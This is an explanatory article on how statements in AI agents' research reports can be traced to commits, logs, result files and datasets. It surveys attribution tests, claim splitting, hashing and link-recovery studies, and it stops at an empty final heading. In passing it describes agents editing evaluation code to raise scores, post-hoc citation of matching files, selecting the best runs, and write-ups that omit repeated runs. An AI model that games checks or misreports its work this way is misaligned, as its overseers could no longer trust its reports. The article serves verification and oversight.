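# Tracing statements in AI-written reports to code, logs and data

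## What does it mean to trace a statement in an AI report to its source?

Tracing a statement in an AI-written report means connecting it to a stored record that gives a reader reason to believe it, such as a code change, a line in a log, a results file or a dataset. Historians do something similar with footnotes, and accountants with receipts. The AI case differs because the system that writes the report also did the work, often with nobody watching. The recorded history of how a value or statement came about is called its provenance.

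These systems are AI agents, which Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines as systems based on a large language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. An agent plans its own steps, runs programs and corrects its errors, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed for that essay, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments their agents ran overnight. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI researchers already often run several coding agents at once. The agents write code and carry out experiments, while people set priorities and assess the results. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and that the number of experiments per researcher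 was the highest since the company began tracking it.

Someone who has to assess that much work will mostly read reports. If a human analyst wrote the report, a colleague can question them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it, though they may use its numbers to decide whether to fund a project or adopt a method. Relying on the report alone is risky. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to fifteen science papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check.

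### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose an agent is improving a program whose code is stored in ordinary text files. Programmers save versions of those files with a tool such as Git, and each saved version is called a commit. Git's official glossary describes a commit as a snapshot of the whole project, stored with its author, its date and its "parents", the commits that came directly before it. Git names each commit by a hash, usually 40 characters long, which it computes from the commit's contents, so changing one letter in a file gives the next commit a different hash. A hash in a report therefore identifies one exact version of the code, and in practice nobody can change that version later and keep the same hash.

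A diff is a comparison of two versions. A minus sign marks each line that disappeared and a plus sign each line that came in, and one continuous block of such changes is a hunk. A very small hunk might look like this:

```
- warmup_steps = 0
+ warmup_steps = 500
```

As a program runs, it adds lines to a log in time order, such as "step 3,900, error 0.31" or "restored from step 4,000". At the end it usually writes a result file, which may hold only a few names and numbers, such as "accuracy: 0.914". Commits, diffs, logs, result files and datasets are all artifacts, the stored products of the work.

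The transcript records what the agent did as well as what the program did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. Each transcript is equivalent to dozens of pages, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

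They also mix strong and weak evidence. Tool output can count as a measurement, but the agent's own messages are just more claims. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". Whether the customer has a seat depends on the reservation in the database, not on that message. Similarly, if an agent wrote "run 7 finished at 91.4%" to itself during the work, that message is only an earlier copy of the report's claim, so a link to it gives the reader no independent evidence.

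### Six statements about a classifier

In a simple invented example, an agent has to improve a small classifier, a program that learns to sort pictures into categories by training on pictures whose categories are known. Training adjusts the classifier a little at each step. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and a schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. The agent adds a warm-up to the schedule, so that the learning rate climbs to its normal value over the first 500 steps.

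Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the pictures. The agent therefore trains the classifier five times without the warm-up and five times with it, and within each set every run has its own seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the finished classifier sorts correctly. In percent, from lowest to highest, the runs give:

- before: 89.8, 90.0, 90.1, 90.2, 90.4
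- after: 90.8, 91.0, 91.1, 91.4 (run 7), 91.7

The five values in the first row sum to 450.5, so their mean is 90.1. Those in the second row sum to 456.0, so their mean is 91.2. The agent then writes a report with six claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

| | Claim | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The learning-rate schedule now starts with 500 warm-up steps. | The diff of the training code |
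| S2 | Run 7 reached 91.4% accuracy. | The result file of run 7 |
| S3 | Mean accuracy over five seeds rose from 90.1% to 91.2%. | All ten result files and the arithmetic |
| S4 | The warm-up caused the gain. | The ten result files, the full diff, the settings of each run and an argument |
| S5 | No evaluation code changed. | Every change between the first commit and the last |
| S6 | One run crashed and resumed from step 4,000. | The log of that run, and the logs of the other nine |

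S2 is easy to trace because the reader only has to compare it with one number in one file. S1 is just as easy to trace as a statement about the code, because the hunk above shows the change. But a reader may well take S1 as a statement about the runs too, and a setting can be in the code without taking effect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a paper that describes a model term that the final simulation never applies. To rule out a similar problem for S1, the reader would want a log of the learning rates that a run actually used.

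No result file contains the averages in S3. If the agent saved a summary file with 90.1 and 91.2 in it, that helps, but the summary also needs tracing. S4 is harder to trace because arithmetic alone can't show that the warm-up caused the improvement. The worst run with the warm-up (90.8) beat the best run without it (90.4), so luck with the seeds is an unlikely explanation. But if the same diff also doubled the length of training, the ten numbers could be exactly the same even if the warm-up contributed nothing.

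S5 is a claim of absence, so no single line can confirm it. The reader has to go through every change from start to finish and know which files count as evaluation code, meaning the code that computes the accuracy. The claim matters because an agent that edits this code can raise the reported accuracy without improving the classifier. For S6, one log is enough to show that a run crashed and restarted, but S6 also implies that no other run did, so the reader has to check all ten logs.

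### The "according to" test

How much does an artifact have to contain before it supports a claim? Research on language models has a standard starting point for this, a definition by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They wrote it for systems that answer questions, summarise news articles or describe tables, and named the property "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. In its simplest form it applies to a statement *s*, made at a time *t*, that a reader can understand without any surrounding text. The statement has the property if it meets two conditions:

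1. Along with *s*, the system supplies *P*, a set of parts of some underlying body of material *K*.
2. A generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", taking *s* as of time *t*.

Rashkin and colleagues had web pages and databases in mind for *K*, but their definition also allows *K* to be the folder in which an agent worked and *P* to be one hunk or one result file. It sounds fine to say "According to the result file of run 7, run 7 reached 91.4% accuracy", but not "According to the ten result files, the warm-up caused the gain".

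Much of the definition deals with sentences that can't be understood on their own. In the paper's main example, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". That answer can't be tested against a source until it is spelled out as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". Rashkin and colleagues call the spelled-out version an explicature. Their full definition requires the sentence to have a clear explicature and applies the "according to" test to it. Agents' reports are full of sentences that need to be spelled out in this way. For example, a reader can't test "It reached 91.4%" without knowing which run "it" refers to.

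To see whether people could apply the test, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators and had five judge each example. The annotators first decided whether the text made sense. They did this without seeing the source, because readers who can see it tend to forgive vague sentences. They then checked the text against the source and had to fail it for even one unsupported detail, misleading wording or missing context. Agreement between annotators was moderate to high.

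The definition allows a statement to be supported by several parts of a source, with some reasoning over them. For example, the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, can support the statement that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. Rashkin and colleagues list this among the difficult cases because the hearer has to add the running times and assume that all three refer to the same edition. S3 is a similar case, with ten files instead of three films.

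The definition deliberately leaves out the quality of the source. It takes *P* as a reference and leaves the factual correctness of *s* to other tests. It also sets no condition on how the system arrived at *s*. These omissions are reasonable when the source is a news article that existed before the system wrote anything, but they are more of a problem when the source is a file the agent made an hour earlier.

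### Four questions about a link

Now suppose the agent links each of the six claims to the artifact it offers as the source. A reader can ask whether the link opens, whether the artifact supports the claim, whether the claim came from that artifact, and whether the claim is true.

A program can quickly answer the first question. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that references to documents that do not exist, which early versions of ChatGPT often produced, are relatively easy to spot. Files that change are a little harder to check. A link to "latest results" will still open after the next experiment has overwritten the file, but the reader will find that experiment's numbers instead of the ones the report used. Citing a commit hash prevents this for code, but logs and result files are often kept outside Git.

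The other three answers usually agree, so it is tempting to treat them as one. Each can fail while the other two hold.

In the S5 example, the agent has made four commits. It looks at the diff of the last one, finds only training code, writes that no evaluation code changed, and links that diff. The claim came from the diff, but even if the claim is true, the diff does not support it, because it does not show what changed in the three earlier commits.

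S2 can be true and supported by the file it links to, even if the agent got the figure from somewhere else. Suppose the agent writes 91.4 because the figure appears in one of its own earlier messages, then searches the folder for a file that agrees and links the result file of run 7. The agent did not use that file to write the claim. If the figure had been wrong, the agent would still have looked for a match, and in a folder with thousands of numbers it might have found one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model has already learned from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then cites a page that agrees. A model that relied on the page would produce the same output, so readers can't tell from the answer alone whether the page was used.

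Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Here it is more convenient to use "faithful" for the causal influence alone, because the linked source in the S5 case influenced the statement without supporting it.

The origin of a claim matters little when a reader can confirm the claim by opening the file and seeing 0.914, as with S2. It matters more when looking at the file does not settle the question, as with S4. Wallat and colleagues make a similar argument about legal and medical documents, where checking support takes a close understanding of the text. Origin also matters for claims that nobody checks, because the reader is then relying on how the agent works in general.

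A statement can also be false even though its source supports it. Suppose an old bug makes the evaluation program count every picture it cannot open as correct. The agent accurately copied 0.914 from the result file of run 7, but the classifier's real accuracy is 89%. S5 is still true but doesn't help, because the bug was there before the agent started. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give the same caveat for a program they built to check reported numbers. A pass means that the recorded artifacts support the number, but the experiment may still be flawed. Their main finding was that most of the unsupported numbers they examined were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. They advise readers to ask which run produced a number, not just whether it appears somewhere in the files.

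A report can still mislead when all four answers are yes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which two AI models had to invent a better training method. Both got stuck and then repeated near-identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. One model's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other's left them out. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and researchers had to check each result.

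The classifier report could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent trained with the warm-up twenty times and kept the best five runs. Every link under S3 would open, the files would support the averages, and the agent would have used those files. The sentence would arguably be true as worded, and it would also pass the "according to" test because the agent chose *P*. The other fifteen logs would show the selection, but no claim in the report links to them.

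## What must a claim and its link contain before anyone can check them?

S3, the claim that mean accuracy over five seeds rose from 90.1% to 91.2%, depends on several statements, any of which could be false. Either mean could be wrong, or one of them could cover four runs instead of five. The agent could have swapped the two sets of runs, in which case accuracy fell. It could also have used different test pictures for each set, so that the comparison would mean little. Before anyone can check a link under S3, somebody has to decide which of these statements the link should support.

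### Splitting a sentence into claims

Automatic fact-checkers usually split such sentences. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes the common pipeline. A language model breaks the text into smaller claims, a search finds evidence for each, and a verifier, which is a program or model, scores each claim on whether the evidence supports it. A formula then combines the scores. Researchers call the splitting step decomposition and the smallest pieces atomic facts.

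When a sentence is split into separate claims, it isn't obvious where to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It splits into one claim per state, but nothing prevents further splitting, down to "California exists". They therefore judge a split by whether the claims follow from the original sentence, together cover everything in it that someone could check, and each keep the context they need.

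Splitting a text into separate claims can easily remove context needed to check them. In one example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles supports government regulations, and the splitter produces the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and call the claim false. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for each version separately and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims across four splitting methods and two search engines.

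In an agent's report, the lost context is more likely to be a run, a metric or a dataset. Restoring it takes some guesswork. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's splitting method, puts inferred words in brackets and sets aside any sentence that is still ambiguous given the surrounding text. "It reached 91.4%" would become "[Run 7] reached 91.4% [accuracy on the test pictures]", so the reader can see which words the agent did not write.

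Every step can add errors. Hu and colleagues looked at cases where a verifier judged the whole text correctly but the split text wrongly. Some splits had dropped context, including comparisons and causes, and others had left vague references, repeated simple facts in many fragments or changed the meaning. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on a method for checking veterinary answers, reports mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 split passages inspected by hand.

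S3 is hard to check because it compares two numbers. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, lists comparisons among the hard claims because a system has to split them around their quantities and then reason about the quantities together. The table below splits S3 into five parts and tests three possible links. It assumes that each result file records the run's accuracy and seed, and whether the run used the warm-up.

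| Part of S3 | Five result files, with warm-up | All ten result files | Summary file with only "90.1" and "91.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean without the warm-up was 90.1% | No | Yes | Only repeats it |
| The mean with the warm-up was 91.2% | Yes | Yes | Only repeats it |
| Each mean covers five seeds | For one mean | Yes | No |
| The mean rose | No | Yes | If both figures are right |
| Both means measure the same thing | No | No | No |

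The last row needs the versions of the test pictures and the evaluation code, and none of the three links provides either. If the agent had switched to easier pictures between the two sets of runs, the ten files could look the same.

### How the split changes the verdict

Combining the scores can hide that gap. Suppose a verifier gives the first four parts of S3 0.95 each and the last part 0.2. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, 5 / (4/0.95 + 1/0.2) = 0.54, and their pipeline accepts anything above 0.5, so S3 would pass. Taking the lowest score instead would reject S3, but they avoided that rule because a single verifier mistake could cause a good claim to be rejected. For a reader of an agent's report, the five separate results are probably more useful than either combined score.

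Splitting a claim into smaller ones does not reliably make the verdict more accurate. Hu and colleagues tested this on short claims from Wikipedia. A strong verifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) fell from 80.0% with whole claims to 71.1% when they split each claim into about four pieces. A much weaker verifier's rose from 54.8% to 56.9%. Their explanation is that small claims are easier to judge but each extra piece adds some noise, and a strong verifier gains less from having easier claims.

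Newer models have not changed this for short claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested three splitting methods with a 397-billion-parameter model on claims that came with their evidence. Checking the whole claim still scored best, though only narrowly ahead of the paper's own method, which keeps a base fact and attaches its conditions as separate qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes one base fact with two qualifiers, so a wrong year makes one of three units false instead of the whole claim. S2 would fit this format well, with "on the test pictures" as a qualifier.

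Splitting a text into atomic facts can do more damage when the text is longer. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had verifiers check 276 medical answers, once as atomic facts and once as groups of related clauses. They measured F1 on false statements, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the verifier's "false" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of false statements it finds). With the strongest verifier, F1 rose from 0.32 for atomic facts to 0.43 for groups formed by people. To test whether clearer wording explained the gain, they also reworded the atomic facts without grouping them. Rewording explained only about a quarter of the improvement where groups joined several facts. When a model formed the groups, only the strongest of the six verifiers clearly improved.

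Among the groups that joined several facts, those with causes and conditions gained most. "A because B" can be wrong even if A and B are both true, which is the risk with S4. Someone who split "the warm-up caused the gain" into "the agent added a warm-up" and "accuracy rose" could confirm both without testing the cause.

*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) describes a related failure, in which each document supports one part of a claim but the documents do not describe the same event. When models split claims rigidly into who, what, when, where, why and how, accuracy dropped by as much as 27.6 percentage points. Rechecking the extracted passages against the full claim recovered about half of the loss. It seems right to treat S3 the same way, by splitting it to find which part lacks evidence and then judging the original sentence against all the evidence together.

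### How small a target should a link have?

A link can point to a whole repository (the stored project with its history), a file, a function, a hunk, a line or one cell of a table. A repository usually contains the evidence, but the reader has to find it. A link to the single line "warmup_steps = 500" may be too narrow, because the line does not show whether the training program ever reads that setting. The hunk also shows the old value, which the reader needs to check the word "now" in S1, and the surrounding function may show where the setting takes effect. A table cell containing 91.4 is hard to interpret without its row and column headings.

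*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much it helps to point to the exact evidence for each part of a claim. The researchers split 399 claims from Twitter rumours into parts and had people mark the passages that settled each part. A model given the whole claims and all the evidence had an F1 of 0.56. Its F1 rose to 0.63 when each part came with its matching passage. When each part came with all the evidence instead, F1 was 0.59, which was not a clear improvement over 0.56.

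In both split versions, the model also received the correct verdict on every part. Without those verdicts, the score with matching passages fell to 0.55, slightly below that of the unsplit version. When the verdicts came from a model instead of people, the score was 0.60 with matching passages and 0.43 with repeated evidence. So the parts must still be judged correctly even when the links are precise, and pasting the same folder link under every part of S3 looks like a poor choice.

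A link can point to a few lines of a file and still record where they came from. The software hash identifier (SWHID), which became an international standard in 2025, can do both. According to SWHID's *Qualified identifiers*, an identifier starts with a hash of the file's contents and can add a range of lines or bytes, the file's path, the commit that contains it and where someone found it. The specification recommends including as many of these details as possible when sharing an identifier.

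### Keeping the address fixed

Code links often break because they name a branch, a line of development whose latest commit keeps changing. GitHub's *Getting permanent links to files* explains that a normal link on the code-hosting site shows the newest version of a file, so a later reader may see different contents. makandra's *Getting permanent links to files on Github or Gitlab* warns that a link to a line number points to the wrong line if someone inserts or deletes a line above it. Putting the commit hash in the link solves both problems.

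Sites also disappear. Gitorious, which hosted the repository cited in the SWHID specification's example, shut down in 2015. A hash lets a reader recognise a copy found elsewhere, though it cannot bring the file back. Anyone with a copy can compute the identifier and check the copy without asking a central registry, which ISO/IEC (2025) describes as a key property of the format. For code in Git, this takes almost no extra work, because adding a short prefix to a commit hash turns it into a valid identifier (*Archiving and referencing source code with Software Heritage*, 2020).

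A commit hash does not cover files outside Git, such as a log that the next run overwrites. A log's hash changes even if new lines are only added to the end, so the agent should save a copy of the log when it writes the report and put that copy's hash in the link. A publisher could alter a dataset and still label it "version 2", but a hash of the data would reveal the change.

One hash can cover thousands of files. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) describes how this works in a Merkle structure, where each folder's hash depends on the hashes of everything inside it, and the commit's hash depends on the top folder's hash. Changing one byte in a file therefore changes the hash of every folder that contains it, as well as the commit's hash.

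If two hashes match, the reader has, for practical purposes, the same bytes that somebody hashed earlier. A match does not show that the contents are true or that a particular program produced them. If an agent changed 0.904 to 0.914 by hand before computing the hash, the hashes would still match. A mismatch can be harmless, for example when a rerun's log differs only in its timestamps.

A result can also be outdated even though its file matches its hash. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) gives the example of a project in which a script in step 2 makes a data file for step 8. An agent later changes the script without telling the researcher, which leaves the result of step 8 out of date. The old result file still matches its hash. To notice the problem, a reader has to know which version of the code produced the file.

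### Minimum links for S1 and S2

For S1, the link needs two commits, because a diff compares two versions. With invented and shortened hashes, it could look like this:

```
claim    At commit 7be2, the learning-rate schedule
         starts with 500 warm-up steps.
where    project repository
before   commit 41d0
after    commit 7be2
part     train.py, lines 38-52
```

The revised claim specifies a commit instead of "now", and the line range includes both the setting and the code that uses it. This is enough for a statement about the code, but for a statement about the runs, the link must also include the log of learning rates.

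S2 needs rewording too, because "reached" could refer to the best moment during training or to the finished classifier:

```
claim    Run 7 had 91.4% accuracy on the test pictures
         at the end of training.
where    project archive
file     run-7.json, hash c53a
part     accuracy = 0.914
code     commit 7be2
data     test pictures, hash 08f6
```

The first four entries let a reader confirm the number. The last two describe what the number measures, and they help only if they are right. If an agent fills them in from memory afterwards, someone has to check them too.

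### Levels of traceability for a whole project

In November 2026 Barnes, an astronomer, proposed the PROOF Ladder (provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability), a scale for research done with coding agents. Each of its six levels adds to the ones below. It borrows mainly from a scheme software suppliers use to show that nobody has tampered with their code.

| Level | What it adds |
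|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Code and data under version control, with tests covering most of the code |
| 2. Published | Public data and a statement of how the researchers used and controlled AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions for regenerating the results, and hashes to compare them byte by byte |
| 4. Traceable | A public history of every artifact back to the raw data, all prompts and a supervision log |
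| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis with a different AI agent, agreeing within ranges stated in advance |
| 6. Attested | Public confirmation by independent people who regenerated the results |

The supervision log at Level 4 covers what the prompts leave out, such as a researcher's hand edits to a script, which no transcript will contain. Barnes wants the log to record every file change and its time, whoever or whatever made it, and to explain the steps the researcher took without AI.

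Publishing the full prompts matters because summaries can be unreliable. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured accounts of how the agent had made its decisions. Similarly, *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) gives a middle grade for excerpts of prompts and requires full logs and intermediate drafts for a higher one.

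Barnes states that even a Level 6 result can be wrong, because the observations could be corrupt or every agent could introduce the same bug. The ladder also grades whole projects rather than individual sentences. A Level 4 project should contain everything a reader needs to trace S2, but the report could still leave the reader to search for it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a prototype that works on a smaller scale, keeping a record for each piece of work. For a revised analysis, that record ties together what the researcher asked for, the code the agent suggested, the table that came out, the checks and the decision to accept the change.

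Records like these are hard to add later. Barnes says that a project has to plan for Level 4 from the start. The software Barnes built to help researchers reach higher levels currently stops at Level 3. Agents wrote all of it, and most of the early prompts are lost.

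## How can links between prose and code be recovered after the fact?

The links proposed for S1 and S2 assume that somebody recorded the commit, the file and the lines, but often nobody did. *Establishing Traceability between Release Notes & Software Artifacts* (Nath, Roy and Jahan, 2025) reports that 47% of release artifacts in popular GitHub projects had no links to the underlying changes, and another 12% had broken ones. Without a working link, a reader has to start from the sentence and search for the code, a task software engineers call traceability link recovery. They mostly use it to find the code that implements a requirement (a statement of what a program should do) or the commits that resolved an issue (a bug report or request in a project's tracker).

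Methods for recovering these links have changed a lot, but *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that they all work after the fact, so they can't show whether the agent used the hunk they find.

### Ranking hunks by shared words

In 2002, Giuliano Antoniol and colleagues published *Recovering Traceability Links between Code and Documentation*, an early landmark. Later studies still use the vector space model from that line of work as a baseline. The model treats a text as a bag of words and compares two texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by a measure of how rare the word is in the whole collection.

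The similarity of a sentence *q* and a hunk *d* is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

```
            sum of (weight in q × weight in d) over all words
cos(q, d) = -------------------------------------------------
                       length of q × length of d
```

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. With positive weights, the cosine ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions.

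S1 states that the learning-rate schedule now starts with 500 warm-up steps. Suppose the agent wrote the warm-up as a formula instead of a named setting, and the project has 64 hunks. A word that occurs in *n* of them gets the weight log2(64/*n*), so a word in 16 hunks gets 2, a word in 8 gets 3 and a word in 4 gets 4. For simplicity, each word counts once per text, and symbols, single characters and very common words don't count. The words in S1 then have these weights: learning 2, rate 2, schedule 3, 500 2, warmup 4 and steps 2. The squares of the weights add up to 41, so the length of S1's weight vector is √41, or about 6.40.

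| Hunk | Old line | New line | Weights | Cosine with S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `lr = base` | `lr = base * min(1, t / 500)` | lr 2, base 2, min 2, 500 2 | 4 / (6.40 × 4.00) = 0.16 |
| B | `title("learning rate")` | `title("learning rate schedule")` | title 3, learning 2, rate 2, schedule 3 | 17 / (6.40 × 5.10) = 0.52 |
| C | `warmup_steps = 500` | `warmup_steps = 0` | warmup 4, steps 2, 500 2 | 24 / (6.40 × 4.90) = 0.77 |

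Hunk A is the correct match for S1. Its formula produces the warm-up, since `t` counts training steps. It ranks last because "500" is the only word it shares with S1. Hunk C ranks first, although it switches a warm-up off. Hunk B only changes a chart title.

In real projects, too, the commit worded most like an issue is not always the one that resolved it. *Back to the Basics* (Huang, Widyasari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an issue asking for version 11 of a component called nb-javac. The commit with the most similar wording updates that component for version 12 of the Java development kit, and the commit that resolved the issue ranks lower.

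### Matching different words with similar meanings

Latent semantic indexing, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990, was an early attempt to match texts that use different words. It builds a table with a row for each word and a column for each document, then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, to break the table into patterns of words that tend to occur together. The method keeps only the strongest patterns, describes each text by how much of each pattern it contains, and compares those descriptions with the same cosine formula. If other hunks in the project often contain both "lr" and "schedule", hunk A gets a higher similarity score with S1 even though the two texts share almost no words. A young project may have too little text to reveal such patterns.

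Learned embeddings get around that problem because they come from a neural network already trained on a large amount of other text. The network turns each text into a list of numbers (384 in the model that Huang and colleagues used), and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (Morgan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding search with BM25, a refined word-overlap formula, on three collections of issues and commits. The best embedding search put 82% to 88% of the right commits in its top ten, against 70% to 77% for BM25. Merging the two rankings slightly raised the share of right commits found in the top twenty on two of the collections and lowered it on the third.

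Textual similarity is a weaker guide to links when one of the texts is code. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity*, measured this on 99 projects. For each pair of texts, they divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two texts. The average share was 465% higher in linked pairs than in unlinked ones for issues and commits, but only 94% higher for requirements and code. A language model that judged links by textual similarity also did worse on requirements and code, with an average F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.56 for issues and commits.

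In one example, a requirement about logging in mentions email only once, in a minor step. The file that sends the email belongs to that requirement but consists mostly of database calls. To find such files, researchers add other signals. They follow the imports from a file they have already linked, compare method names separately from the rest of the code, or use an intermediate document that shares words with both the requirement and the code. Zou and colleagues gave several such signals to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its average F1 on twelve projects was 8.84% higher than that of the previous best method. The model also did better with the signals than without them.

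The commit message is the obvious intermediate document between an agent's report and its code. "Add warm-up to schedule" would lead a reader from S1 to hunk A very quickly. But because the message is the agent's own account, it only helps the reader find the evidence and isn't evidence itself.

### Letting a language model decide

Ranking the candidates doesn't settle which ones are real links. In the common two-stage design, an embedding search picks perhaps twenty files, and a language model then checks them one at a time, answering yes or no to whether each is linked to the requirement. This takes little compute, but the model can't recover a link to a file that the search missed.

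Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, measured how many correct files are missed by checking only the top twenty. They used three Java projects, eTour, iTrust and Dronology, which each have between 6,728 and 29,606 possible pairs of a requirement and a file. Only about 1% to 5% of those pairs are real links. The top twenty files contained 80.5% of the correct ones in eTour, 53.1% in iTrust and 44.8% in Dronology, so even a perfect yes-or-no judge could reach an average recall of only 59.5%.

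They then gave GPT-5 the whole codebase with each requirement. They tried a cautious prompt and one that told the model to accept false links rather than miss real ones. In another version, one copy of the model generated arguments for links, another generated arguments against them, and a third gave the final answer.

| Method, all with GPT-5 | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top twenty files, then yes or no | 43.6% | 42.3% |
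| Whole codebase, cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Whole codebase, prompt favouring recall | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Debate, prompt favouring recall | 24.5% | 71.0% |

Reading everything helped, but the largest gain in recall came from asking for more links, and most of the extra links were wrong. In eTour, the third method proposed 1,141 links, of which 269 were right, so a person checking them would have to open about four files to find one that belonged. That may be acceptable in a safety review, but probably not for a reader who wants to check one sentence.

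One eTour requirement, about a tourist leaving feedback on a site, should be linked to six files. The two-stage method found two of them, and GPT-5 with the whole codebase and the cautious prompt found four. One of the files GPT-5 missed never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments. Comments in the code can also mislead the model. The eTour developers wrote theirs in Italian, and in the English version one comment describes a function as returning nothing when it finds a match, but the function actually returns nothing when it finds no match. Such an error hardly affects word matching because the topic words are still there, but a model that reasons about what the code does can draw the wrong conclusion.

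### How well it works for documentation

Sentences in software documentation resemble S1 more closely than requirements do, because they describe code that already exists. Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability*, linked 112 sections of documentation for the web crawler Crawl4AI to 29 pieces of code, and 32 sections for the data catalogue Unity Catalog to 76 pieces. A piece could be a class, a method or a single setting. Both projects were newer than the models' training data. The models received one section at a time, along with all the candidate code.

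| Method | Crawl4AI: precision / recall / F1 | Unity Catalog: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3 / 68.0 / 79.4 | 87.0 / 74.8 / 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 / 53.0 / 68.5 | 99.7 / 53.2 / 69.3 |
| o3-mini | 98.5 / 58.0 / 73.0 | 100.0 / 47.3 / 64.2 |
| TF-IDF | 50.3 / 58.7 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 62.6 / 69.3 |
| BM25 | 33.4 / 65.0 / 44.1 | 12.9 / 40.0 / 19.5 |
| CodeBERT embeddings | 22.8 / 87.7 / 36.2 | 6.4 / 100.0 / 12.0 |

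The models rarely proposed a wrong link, but they missed between a quarter and a half of the right ones. All three models are old, so current ones would probably find more. The comparison also favors the three baselines, because the researchers chose each cut-off score using the test data. Even so, TF-IDF matched GPT-4o on Unity Catalog.

The precision looks far better than in the requirements study, partly because the task is easier. In Crawl4AI about one possible pair in five is a real link, compared with one in twenty or fewer in the Java projects. This share matters because it equals the precision a method would get by linking every possible pair. Unity Catalog has 2,432 possible pairs and 155 real links, so linking every pair gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 6.4%, which is exactly what CodeBERT achieved.

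Most of the wrong links came from guesses based on names. For example, Claude wrongly identified the class CosineStrategy as a subclass of ChunkingStrategy. In Crawl4AI, the documentation named the code explicitly in 45% to 49% of the links that the models found, but in only 9% to 18% of those they missed. An agent could therefore make its report much easier to trace by writing "`warmup_steps` in `train.py`" instead of "the schedule".

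The format of the request mattered even more. When Alor and colleagues put all sections and all code into one prompt, Claude's recall fell to about 3%, probably because the model stopped listing links long before covering them all. Anyone who asks a model to link a whole report in one prompt should check whether the list stops early.

Finding a link is also easier than explaining it. A second language model judged the explanations for the correctly found links, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Between 42.9% and 71.1% of the explanations were fully correct, depending on the model and project, and more than 97% were at least partly correct. Most of the flawed explanations left something out. For example, one might describe a function as retrieving results but omit that it returns them one page at a time.

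Some links run through several pieces of code. A sentence about a crawler's default number of simultaneous requests might link to the method that reads the setting, and from there to the constant that holds the default. The models reproduced the whole chain in 66% to 80% of cases for Unity Catalog, which has structured reference pages, and in 13% to 31% for Crawl4AI, which has tutorials. They almost always got at least one end right, but this is weak evidence of skill because the prompt supplied both ends. For S1, a reader would look at the middle of the chain to see whether the setting takes effect.

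### How well it works for issues, commits and release notes

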